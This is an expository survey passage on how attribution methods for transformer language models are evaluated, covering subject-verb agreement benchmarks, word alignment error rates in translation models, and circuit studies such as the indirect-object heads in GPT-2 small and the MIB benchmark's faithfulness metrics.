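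*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras et al., 2025) reported the error. With labels that follow the grammatical link between each verb and its subject, the mean reciprocal rank of ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81. The plain gradient scored between 0.42 and 0.51 on the four subsets of the old data and 0.55 on the new data. The wrong labels had therefore lowered ALTI-Logit's score more than the gradient's, making the gap between them look smaller. Random attributions scored between 0.25 and 0.33 on the old data and 0.36 on the new, so the new test is not much easier. The two datasets also keep different sentences, so the labels may not account for the whole change.

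### Six models on the corrected labels

Arras and colleagues started from 29,985 Wikipedia sentences, each with one to four attractors. They removed sentences where the two verb forms were identical, the parser did not label the subject as an ordinary one, or the verb was not in the present tense, which left 28,786. They then dropped a few hundred more for each model, mainly because its tokenizer split one of the verb forms. The models chose the correct form in 92 to 97 percent of the sentences. The results below cover only those sentences and are again given as mean reciprocal rank.

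| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP, constant attention | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Plain gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient × input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
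| Random | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit was the best method on both GPT-2 models, and AttnLRP was the best on both Llama models, so testing only GPT-2 would have led to the wrong recommendation for Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the two families have mostly similar components.

ALTI-Logit and the older form of LRP, which both treat attention weights as constants, beat AttnLRP on GPT-2 but lost to it on Llama. The reversal may have to do with how much the subject influences the attention weights themselves. In heat maps of five sentences on Llama 3.2 1B, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to the subject but also to the start token, which may be another reason it lost there. If the start token ranks first and the subject second, the reciprocal rank is only 0.5. Arras and colleagues don't report scores with the start token left out.

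The choice of measure matters, though less than the choice of model. By relevance mass, LRP with constant attention scored slightly higher than ALTI-Logit on both GPT-2 models (0.367 against 0.342 on the small one).

Gradient × input was no better than random on GPT-2 small and only somewhat better on Llama. On BERT it scored about twice the random level but far below the plain gradient, which was the best method on BERT base. The plain gradient also did much better than gradient × input on BERT in the planted-clue results. On Llama, however, the plain gradient was close to random.

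A method that fails to find the deciding word may still find the right components. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranked attention heads and feed-forward blocks on four agreement tasks and scored how well the top-ranked components reproduced the model's behaviour. Gradient × input scored 1.10 to 1.26, and AttnLRP scored 1.09 to 1.25. On four arithmetic tasks, gradient × input fell to 0.14, while AttnLRP scored 0.72 to 1.19.

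BERT's scores aren't comparable with the other models' scores. Arras and colleagues attribute BERT's lower scores to its tokenizer, but BERT also received the whole sentence, while GPT-2 and Llama received only the words before the verb. BERT's inputs averaged 30 tokens, compared with 11 for the other two models. Half of the GPT-2 inputs had eight tokens or fewer, so the subject was often one of the first few words. A baseline that scores words by position might therefore do well, but the study's only baseline is random scores.

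### What nobody has tested on these sentences

Arras and colleagues left out attention rollout and ALTI because earlier studies had found them weaker than methods that divide up the logit, and because their scores are not specific to one predicted word. The second reason applies directly to agreement, but the earlier studies mostly used other tasks, other models or deletion tests. The benchmark also omits raw weights, norm-weighted attention, value zeroing and erasure. ALTI-Logit's score of 0.808 therefore supports a method that combines attention weights with value vectors, the output matrix and the mixing between layers. It does not show how often a plain heat map would find the subject. No study here has measured erasure against the corrected labels.

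Newer work has tested rollout on larger models, but by masking words. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared last-layer attention, average attention and rollout with a new method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using factual prompts and film reviews. The existing methods all did much worse on the reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. The choice of test also affects comparisons between forms of LRP. When *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) masked the top-ranked words to turn language models away from wrong answers, AttnLRP and LRP with constant attention performed about equally well, but on the agreement sentences with Llama 3.2 1B they scored 0.814 and 0.533.

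## Word alignment in machine translation

Translation can supply a known answer for almost every word, whereas a grammar test has only one per sentence. People who know both languages can mark which source word each translated word corresponds to, and these markings are called word alignments. Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, explains that they were a basic component of the statistical translation systems that preceded neural ones. Word alignments also inspired the attention mechanism, so many people have treated a translation model's attention weights as an alignment.

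Most of the experiments used encoder-decoder models. The encoder turns each token of the source sentence into a vector. The decoder writes the translation one token at a time, and each of its layers has an extra attention block that takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder. Each row of weights in this block covers only the source tokens and sums to 1, whether or not the next word depends on the source.

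### Links and the alignment error rate

An alignment is a set of links between words in the two sentences. Many links are one-to-one, but the German word "übermorgen" corresponds to all four words of "the day after tomorrow". Function words often have no clear counterpart, so annotators mark some links as sure and others as only possible. Every sure link also counts as possible. If *A* is the set of predicted links, *S* the sure links and *P* the possible ones, the alignment error rate is

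$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Suppose a model translates "Wir danken dem Ausschuss" as "We thank the committee". Annotators mark We–Wir, thank–danken and committee–Ausschuss as sure, and the–dem as possible but not sure. An attribution method predicts We–Wir, thank–danken, the–dem and committee–dem. Two of its four links are sure and three are possible, counting the sure ones, so the alignment error rate is 1 − (2 + 3)/(4 + 3) = 0.286. Studies usually report this as a percentage, and lower is better.

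A method can lower its alignment error rate by leaving out doubtful links. If the method made no prediction for "committee", its error rate would fall to 1 − (2 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.167, although it would still have missed "Ausschuss". *Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, a blog post by the translation company RWS, cites two earlier papers for the view that the measure is inadequate.

### Turning scores into links

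The usual rule links each translated word to the one source word with the highest score. In English-to-German translation, it can therefore link "übermorgen" to only one word of "the day after tomorrow". Many studies train a second model for the opposite direction and merge the two alignments.

Annotators align whole words, but the models split rare words into pieces. Kobayashi and colleagues average the scores over the pieces of a translated word, because each piece has its own row of weights. They add the scores over the pieces of a source word, because those pieces share the weight within one row. The encoder also receives an end-of-sentence token, which annotators never align. Kobayashi and colleagues treat a link to this token as no link, so in the example above, a row for "committee" that peaked at this token would give the lower error rate of 0.167.

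The experimenter also has to choose which translation to explain. In forced decoding, the decoder receives a human translation word by word, and the experimenter scores each next word of that translation even if the model would have chosen another. Annotated alignments exist for such translations. In free decoding, the experimenter explains the model's own translation and must align it by hand or with an automatic aligner.

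Forced decoding puts attention weights at a disadvantage. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) point out in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* that the model computes its weights before it picks a word. A translation of "Gestern kam der Bericht" could start with "Yesterday" or "The". The two English words correspond to different source words, but the attention weights at the first step are the same for both. A gradient or erasure score depends on the chosen word, so it can differ between them.

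### Attention against gradients

Ding and colleagues trained three kinds of translation model and computed attention and gradient scores for each. For the transformer, they averaged the last layer's attention weights over its heads. Their main gradient score was gradient × input, computed on the probability of the translated word. They compared it with an older score, the average absolute value of the gradient's coordinates. The table gives error rates in percent for German to English with forced decoding, on 508 hand-aligned sentence pairs.

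| Score | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Attention weights, averaged over noisy inputs | 40.2 | 47.3 | 55.8 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 39.0 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
| Mean absolute gradient, with SmoothGrad | 40.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| Gradient × input | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Gradient × input, with SmoothGrad | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

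GIZA++, a statistical aligner that learns from translated texts and doesn't use the translation model, had an error rate of 21.0. A faster program of the same kind, fast-align, had an error rate of 28.4, slightly worse than the convolutional network's best.

In the transformer, gradient × input without smoothing did much worse than attention weights. Ding and colleagues conclude that the transformer is so non-linear that the slope at the exact input is a poor guide to a word's overall effect. In one of their sentences, the link between "wir" and "we" scored very low without smoothing but was the strongest link for "we" with smoothing. The mean absolute gradient did not fail in the same way (51.1), so the size of the gradient still contained useful information. The weak point is probably the gradient's direction. Gradient × input depends on the signs of the gradient's coordinates, so sign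 errors can move a word from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Averaging over 30 noisy copies of the input would cancel many of these errors.

Attention weights got worse when Ding and colleagues averaged them over noisy inputs, as SmoothGrad does, so adding noise does not help by itself. SmoothGrad also did poorly on LLaMA 2, so it doesn't work for every transformer.

Ding and colleagues had no separate development set with hand-made alignments, so they tuned the noise on 30 of the 508 German–English test sentences, using the transformer, and kept those sentences in the reported results. The effect was probably small, because the tuning led them to the noise level originally recommended for SmoothGrad on images. The transformer's results for the other five translation directions don't depend on these sentences, and SmoothGrad lowered the error there by 10 to 23 points compared with attention.

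The sign of the score also matters. In one sentence, the mean absolute gradient gave the German word "nur" (only) a high score for "should", although the human translation left "nur" out. Gradient × input gave the pair a large negative score, which means "nur" made "should" less likely. On the convolutional network, the signed score with SmoothGrad beat the unsigned one by 13 points.

Ding and colleagues found that concentrated attention was not necessarily accurate. Of the three models they compared, the transformer had the most concentrated attention weights but the highest error.

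With free decoding, the transformer's scores were 50.2 for attention, 76.7 for gradient × input and 26.6 for SmoothGrad. Here the reference alignments came from an automatic aligner, so SmoothGrad's improvement may partly reflect easier or more literal translations.

### Erasure and the choice of layer

The attention score of 53.4 comes from the transformer's last layer. In *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) computed the error for every decoder layer of their own six-layer transformers, summing the attention weights across all heads.

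| Direction | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 88.4 | 72.1 | 56.7 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 94.0 |
| Chinese to English | 73.3 | 52.7 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 86.9 | 92.1 |

The middle attention layers aligned words best, and the last layer was almost useless. As a baseline, Li and colleagues linked words purely by how often they occur together in the training texts, which requires no translation model. This baseline scored 53.0 for German and 65.7 for Chinese. For German, even the best attention layer was no better than this baseline.

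Their erasure method sets the embedding of one source word to zero and measures how much the probability of the translated word falls. They also tried replacing the source word with random words, sampled by frequency, and averaging the results. On Chinese to English, the error was 44.9 with one random word and 41.7 with 50, while the zero vector gave 41.8 in a single run. They suggest that zeros work well because dropout, which randomly sets values to zero during training, has prepared the model for them. This explanation is only partly convincing, because dropout usually zeroes scattered coordinates and hardly ever a whole embedding.

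| Method | Chinese to English | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, best layer | 45.2 | 54.0 |
| Erasure | 41.8 | 42.8 |
| Trained alignment model | 38.9 | 39.3 |
| fast-align | 36.6 | 26.6 |

The trained alignment model in the table learns a matrix of about a million numbers that predicts links from the translation model's internal vectors. It learns from links that fast-align produced, so its low error is partly due to fast-align. But the same training gave an error of 54.5 on a one-layer translation model and 38.4 on a four-layer one, so the vectors of better translation models contain more information about alignment.

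Erasure aligned words more accurately than attention in both directions, but less accurately than fast-align. To find out why, Li and colleagues also erased words from the translation written so far, and sorted the translated words by whether erasing a source word or an earlier translated word had the larger effect. About 70 percent depended more on the source. For German to English, the alignment error of erasure was 33.9 on these words and 65.2 on the rest. For example, "a" in "is a world famous navigator" may depend mainly on "is", but a method that can choose only a source word will link "a" to something irrelevant.

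Erasure did better than fast-align on the model's own translations, reversing the order found on human translations. Li and colleagues aligned 200 of the model's Chinese-to-English translations by hand. Erasure had an error rate of 20.4, compared with 25.2 for fast-align and 29.8 for the trained alignment model. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because the translations differ, but the change in order is evidence that some of erasure's error on human translations came from asking the model about words it would not have chosen. Li and colleagues did not report attention on these 200 sentences.

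### The decoder's input and its output

At each step, the decoder receives the last word it produced and predicts the next one. When it translates "ein Schüler" as "a student", it receives "a" and predicts "student". The row of attention weights at that step could be read as the alignment for either word.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that early layers attended to "ein", the source of the decoder's input word "a", while later layers of the same model attended to "Schüler", the source of the output word "student". They therefore computed alignments in two ways, assigning each attention row either to the output word or to the input word. With the second method, the links for each translated word come from the row one step later. Assigning an early layer's rows to the output can shift every link by one word. Koehn and Knowles (2017) had already come to doubt that attention plays the role of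 an alignment after comparing it with fast-align in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, which Ding and colleagues cite for such off-by-one errors in older models.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained a six-layer German-to-English transformer from five random seeds and compared raw attention weights with norm-weighted attention, which had greatly reduced the importance of special tokens in BERT. The table gives the average error over the five seeds under forced decoding. It also includes two corrections from *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021), which used the same setup.

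| Score | Aligned to output word | Aligned to input word |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, average error over layers | 68.4 | 68.5 |
| Raw weights, best layer | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Norm-weighted, average error over layers | 62.9 | 60.4 |
| Norm-weighted, best layer | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Norm-weighted, layer with the largest average norm | 83.0 | 25.0 |
| Raw weights, best layer, end tokens masked | 39.3 | 23.5 |
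| The same, with heads weighted by importance | 38.5 | 22.1 |

The best layer was layer 4 or 5 for the output word and layer 2 for the input word. Norm-weighting lowered the best-layer error by 5 to 6 points, but choosing a good layer lowered error by 20 to 40 points compared with the average over layers. Someone without hand-made alignments can't know which layer is best. Kobayashi and colleagues tried choosing the layer with the largest average norm, which worked perfectly for the input word but very badly for the output word, with an error of 83.0.

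Results also varied between seeds. With the single head that had the largest average norm, aligned to the input word, four seeds gave errors between 23.6 and 25.7 and one gave 77.5. Doubling the number of heads per layer to eight raised the best-layer error on the input word from 29.8 to 38.7 for raw weights, but only from 25.0 to 26.3 for norm-weighted attention.

The lower errors for the input word don't mean that attention explains the predictions better. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that in forced decoding the input word is always correct, whereas the decoder may fail to predict the output word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà object that aligning the input word mainly shows how well the model matches a word it has already been given to the source, and so reveals little about what determined the next word. Kobayashi and colleagues compare SmoothGrad's error of 36.4 with 25.0 for norm-weighted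 attention, but the first is for the output word and the second is for the input word. For the output word, the error was 41.4 for norm-weighted attention in its best layer and 38.5 for the best corrected version of the raw weights, so SmoothGrad was slightly better than both.

### Attention to end tokens

Ferrando and Costa-jussà examined the errors of the best attention layer. For many translated words, the layer gave the largest weight to the end-of-sentence token or the final full stop. These links accounted for 60.6 percent of all errors when the weights were aligned to the output word and 38.7 percent when they were aligned to the input word.

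The end-of-sentence token had a value vector of almost zero length in every head of the model they display. The model shrank this token in four of their five seeds and the full stop in the other. The decoder adds the attention block's output to a vector that represents the translation so far, so when most of the weight goes to the shrunken token, the next word has to come mainly from the translation so far. The model reduces the contribution of the source sentence by attending to the shrunken token, much as BERT does with its separator token.

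To check this, Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured how much each prediction depended on the source sentence and on the translation so far. They added random noise to all the source embeddings, scaled to 1 percent of each embedding's length, and recorded how much the probability of the next word varied. They then repeated this with the words already translated. In their main example, the human translation begins "Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen". "Gentlemen" depended heavily on the translation so far, and a gradient score picked out "ladies". The name "Burtone" was split into three tokens. The first relied almost entirely on the source, while the later ones also drew on the tokens before them. Words that relied on the translation so far tended to give large weights to the end tokens, and the attention block's output vector for them was short.

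They showed the link between attention and contributions in detail for only this sentence. Across the test set, they counted how often each type of word put more than half its attention weight on the end tokens. Prepositions such as "by" and "for" did so 49.1 percent of the time, nouns 24 percent, verbs 12.4 percent and numbers 6.8 percent. This fits the idea that predictable words depend less on the source. But auxiliary verbs (4.5 percent) and determiners (9.4 percent) are often predictable too, and they rarely put that much weight on the end tokens.

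Setting the weights on the end tokens to zero before choosing links lowered the error from 47.7 to 39.3 for the output word and from 29.8 to 23.5 for the input word. Both errors are lower than with norm-weighted attention, so most of the advantage of norm-weighting may come from discounting the same few tokens. The gain is modest, though, given that these tokens were involved in 60.6 percent of the output errors, so the source word with the next-largest weight was evidently often wrong too.

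Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that attention is a suitable way to interpret translation models despite its alignment errors. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that a large weight on an empty token can indicate that a word came mainly from the translation so far. The weight doesn't show which earlier word mattered, and they needed gradients to identify "ladies" as that word. A reader who doesn't know which token is empty would also misinterpret the heat map, and that token changed with the random seed.

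### Whether human alignments test faithfulness

Agreement with human alignments, like agreement with any annotators' marks, measures plausibility, which can be far from faithfulness. For example, GIZA++ has the lowest error for German to English in Ding and colleagues' comparison, but it can't explain a translation model's output because it aligns words without access to that model.

Alignment error rate can even penalize a faithful explanation. In the example above, annotators would probably link "gentlemen" to the German "Kollegen" (colleagues). If the model wrote "gentlemen" because it had just written "ladies and", a method that attributes little of the prediction to the source describes the model correctly, but the missing link counts as an error.

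Ding and colleagues warn of a related problem with their own benchmark. An error can come from the attribution method, from the ambiguity of alignment itself, or from the translation model, which may not have learned the alignment. Their experiments can't separate these three sources. They advise against using word alignment to benchmark gradient-based explanations and recommend simpler tasks such as subject-verb agreement. Agreement has its own labelling problems, but only one word in each sentence determines the answer.

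Some evidence does connect human alignments with the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues checked how often the model's top choice differed from the human translation. For Chinese to English, it differed for 34.9 percent of the words that erasure had aligned correctly and 49.2 percent of the words it had aligned wrongly. For German, the figures were 23.6 and 35.6 percent. A faithful score would produce this pattern, because a model that relies on the wrong source word should make more mistakes. But the study doesn't rule out that difficult words cause both the alignment errors and the translation errors.

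The benchmark is more useful for words that must come from the source, such as names and numbers. An experimenter can replace "Burtone" with another name and check that the translation changes, then score attention and the other methods only on words that pass. Li and colleagues similarly separate source-dependent words from others, but they used erasure to do so, which would favour erasure in a comparison with attention. Replacing words with real alternatives would be fairer, although it is still a form of perturbation.

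Training a model to align words reduces the errors of raw attention but changes what the result explains. In *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019) added a layer that can attend only to the encoder. For each translated word, they adjusted the layer's attention to make it more likely to predict that word. In Ding and colleagues' table, this method has an error of 26.6, about half that of ordinary transformer attention. However, its weights describe the added layer, which the original model doesn't use to translate.

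### Language models that translate

All the error rates above come from small encoder-decoder models trained between 2019 and 2021. Many newer systems translate with a general language model that has no separate encoder. The instructions, the source sentence and the translation so far form a single text, and every row of attention weights covers all of it.

*AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) uses attention in Gemma 4 E4B to translate speech while the speaker is still talking. The model drafts up to 16 tokens, and the system looks up which source word each token attends to most. It keeps the tokens up to the first one whose source word is too far past what the speaker has said so far. For this purpose, the attention weights only need to identify the corresponding source word.

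Each of the model's 336 heads was scored by how often its largest weight within the source sentence fell on the aligned word, and the eight best were kept for each language pair.

| Direction | Eight best heads, % correct | All 336 heads, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 90.4 | 68.5 |
| English to Chinese | 93.5 | 65.8 |
| English to Italian | 91.9 | 67.4 |

(These are accuracies, so higher is better, and they are not comparable with alignment error rates.)

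Averaging attention over heads hides the word alignment, much as averaging over layers did in the older models. The selected heads are mostly in the later layers. Fuxa and Macháček build on a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that a small set of heads tracks word alignment in multilingual language models.

Another language model, GPT-5-mini, supplied the alignments used to choose the heads, so a high score partly measures agreement between two models. Selecting heads by their accuracy also makes the selected group look more accurate than it is unless the final test uses different sentences. The heads' accuracy had little effect on the finished translations. For English to German, the automatic quality score was 0.879 with eight heads and 0.885 with all 336, and selecting heads mainly reduced delay, by about a tenth of a second.

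In 78 test prompts, an average of 17 percent of a drafted word's attention weight fell on the source sentence and 81 percent on other parts of the prompt, including the instructions and the translation so far. A heat map of the full row would look quite different from an alignment, even for heads that align almost perfectly. To recover the alignment, the experimenter has to consider only the weights on the source sentence and pick the largest, which discards any information about how much the source contributed.

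The one-position shift applies to these models too. The model computes the attention row at a translated word's own position after choosing that word, and uses the row one position earlier to choose it. Fuxa and Macháček don't discuss this difference. They compare their selected heads only with the full set, not with norm-weighted attention, gradients or erasure, so their results show that some heads locate the corresponding word, but not whether the model's choice of word depends on those heads.

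Other recent work uses alignments as a tool rather than to explain translations. *TransAlign* (2025) takes word alignments from the encoder of a translation model and uses them to transfer labels from one language to another. On eleven African languages, with one translation system, models trained on the transferred labels scored 75.1 on average, compared with 73.7 and 69.2 when two other neural aligners were used. These scores depend on whether the alignments put labels in the right place, so they again measure agreement with people.

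## Attention patterns and patching effects in circuits

The heads that Fuxa and Macháček selected in Gemma pointed to the right source word more than 90 percent of the time, but the study didn't change those heads to see whether the translation would change. Studies of circuits usually inspect a head's attention pattern and also patch the same head on the same prompts. A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out one task.

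### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Zhang and Wang later tested attribution patching on this name task. GPT-2 small prefers the correct name in 99.3 percent of sentences. The logit difference between the two names averages 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other.

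Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affect the output. Ordinary patching of a head also changes every later head that reads from it, so they replaced the head's output only along the routes to the logits that bypass other heads, a technique they call path patching. They took the replacement activations from a sentence with the same template but three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the answer. Only a few heads had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from 0) lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

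From the last position, the three helpful heads, which Wang and colleagues call name mover heads, gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. For these heads, the weight does indicate the size of the effect. Over 500 examples, the weight on a name correlated above 0.81 with how far the head's output pointed towards that name's logit. To test whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name's position early in the network, passed it through the head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95 percent of samples, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

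Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they write in the opposite direction. With the sign of the head's matrices reversed, the same copying test gave 98 percent, against 12 percent for an average head. Wang and colleagues call them negative name mover heads and speculate that they help the model hedge, which lowers its loss when its guess is wrong. Heat maps of 9.9 and 10.7 would both highlight "Mary", although 9.9 raises the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" and 10.7 lowers it. The copying test can detect this difference without patching, because it uses only the model's matrices and its vectors for names, but neither the attention pattern nor norm-weighted attention can show it.

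The name movers also have to avoid "John". Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four earlier heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) that influence where the name movers attend. When they patched these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so in this case patching explains the attention pattern.

These four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend from the last position to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They carry some information about the name, but the position of the first "John" matters more, even though they don't attend to it. A reader of the heat map would therefore wrongly assume that they mainly pick up the name. Other heads have already written the position of the first "John" into the vector at the second. Two of these earlier heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and two are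 induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John" ("went" in the example). Patching the earlier heads with outputs that signalled a different position reproduced at least 88 percent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching in a different name at the same position reproduced less than 8 percent. The induction heads are therefore doing something other than their usual job of predicting the next token, although their attention pattern on this sentence looks ordinary.

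When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, replacing each with its average output on the three-name sentences, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. They called the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the knockout "backup name mover heads." Before the knockout, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, and two mostly followed the subject. The eight therefore had no shared pattern that could have identified them as a group.

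| Heads | Main attention | What the intervention added |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | last position to "Mary" | patching lowers the logit difference |
| Negative name movers | last position to the names | patching raises it |
| S-inhibition heads | last position to second "John" | they steer the name movers, mostly with the position of the first "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | second "John" to first "John" | they supply that position |
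| Induction heads | second "John" to the word after the first | they supply that position too |
| Backup name movers | mixed | they take over when the name movers are gone |

The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes (the seventh helps the induction heads find their match). With every other head knocked out, its logit difference is 87 percent of the full model's, a gap of 0.46. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came within 0.1, so a circuit can match the model's output more closely while omitting heads that take part. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still agreed. Random removals caused little disagreement, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

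The 26 heads are an imperfect ground truth for benchmarking attention. Path patching identified them, so methods that resemble it have an advantage, and some of the model's behaviour lies outside the circuit. The heads' roles may also not carry over to other models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads with a direct effect, but not all of them attended to the two names.

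### Induction heads and function-vector heads

In GPT-2 small, the experimenters patched first and examined the attention patterns afterwards. Many studies instead start from the pattern and use it to classify a head as an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two approaches on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. They studied 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

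The induction score uses only attention weights. It is the average weight that tokens in the second copy of a repeated random sequence give to the token that followed them in the first copy, taken over 1,000 sequences of 50 random tokens, each repeated once. A head that always puts all its weight on that token scores 1, and a head that spreads its weight evenly over all earlier positions scores about 0.014.

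The other score is causal. It looks for function-vector heads, whose average output on a task can make a model perform that task without useful examples. For each head:

1. Average its output over prompts that each show ten worked examples of one task, such as a word and its translation.
2. Make corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
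3. Replace the head's output on a corrupted prompt with the average from step 1.
4. Measure how much the model's output for the correct answer rises, and average over tasks.

Few heads in the top 2 percent by induction score are also in the top 2 percent by function-vector score. Seven models had no overlap, and the other five had 5 to 15 percent. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. This evidence is limited, because four of the models have at most 144 heads, so each of their lists contains three heads or fewer. The 5 to 15 percent overlap is also more than the 2 percent expected by chance. In most models, the function-vector heads are around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score. The top tenth of heads by attention pattern would therefore probably include many of them, along with many heads that don't matter for the task.

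Yin and Steinhardt then ablated 1 to 20 percent of the heads in order of each score, replacing a head's output with its average over the task prompts. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks not used to compute the function-vector scores. Removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy the most, and removing induction heads hurt it more than removing random heads. But some of the ablated induction heads also scored highly as function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2 percent of function-vector heads, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot. The gap between the effects of removing the two kinds of heads widened with model size, and in the smallest model the effects were similar.

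A pattern-based choice of heads would thus have been reasonable for a 70-million-parameter model and badly wrong for one with 7 billion parameters.

Earlier work had credited induction heads with in-context learning, partly because it measured in-context learning differently. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compared the model's loss, its prediction error, at the 500th and the 50th token of a text. A large improvement means that the model uses the earlier text. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure, the order reversed for models with more than 345 million parameters, and ablating induction heads did more harm than ablating function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as models grew. So the heads identified by their attention patterns matter for predicting ordinary text but hardly matter for learning a task from ten examples.

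*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that ablating most other heads appeared to improve in-context learning, as measured by loss. This is likely because a damaged model predicts early tokens worse, which leaves more room for the context to help later on. The difference in loss between early and late tokens can therefore grow even though the model has become worse at both.

The comparison somewhat favours the function-vector score, which measures an effect on tasks of the same kind as the evaluation, while the induction score measures behaviour on random tokens. A pattern-based score designed for few-shot prompts might have chosen better heads. Attention patterns also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads started with high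 induction scores that later declined. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the function-vector mechanism, but they have not tested this by removing induction heads during training.

### MIB and a planted circuit

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares circuit-finding methods using the same tasks, counterfactual prompts and measures. One method is information flow routes, which Ferrando and Voita built from attention-based contributions. Ferrando and colleagues find it appealing because it needs no counterfactual prompt and avoids interference from self-repair. Most of the other methods estimate or measure the effect of patching an edge, the connection between two components. Edge attribution patching applies the gradient estimate of attribution patching to edges.

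Each method ranks the edges. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked share *k* as a circuit $C_k$, gives everything else its value from the counterfactual run, and records the logit difference *m*. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit recovers:

$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here *N* is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component patched. A score of 1 means that the circuit gives the same logit difference as the full model. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the answer, as the negative name movers do. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two areas. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that perform the task well, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards circuits that behave like the model:

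$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert\, dk$$

Higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0. Suppose method A ranks edges by the absolute size of their effect, and method B ranks helpful edges first and harmful ones last.

| Share of edges kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.925 | 0.075 |
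| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.205 | 0.305 |

Method B scores better on CPR, and method A scores better on CMD. CMD is the more suitable metric for understanding what the model does, including any computation that works against its own answer.

MIB approximates the areas from ten circuit sizes between 0.1 percent and 100 percent of the edges. The integrals run over the share of edges on a linear scale, so half of the range covers circuits with more than half of the edges. Only a hundredth of it covers circuits of up to 1 percent, which a person might be able to read.

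On the name task in GPT-2 small, information flow routes had a CMD of 0.42 and edge attribution patching had 0.03. On Llama 3.1 8B, flow routes scored 0.83, worse than a random ranking at 0.74. Much of this is probably due to a weakness of the method, which follows whatever contributes most to the final vector, including processing that would be the same if the two names swapped roles. The edges that decide between "Mary" and "John" can be a small part of that flow. Llama is also worse at the task. With no examples in the prompt, it produced the right name 69 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for GPT-2 small.

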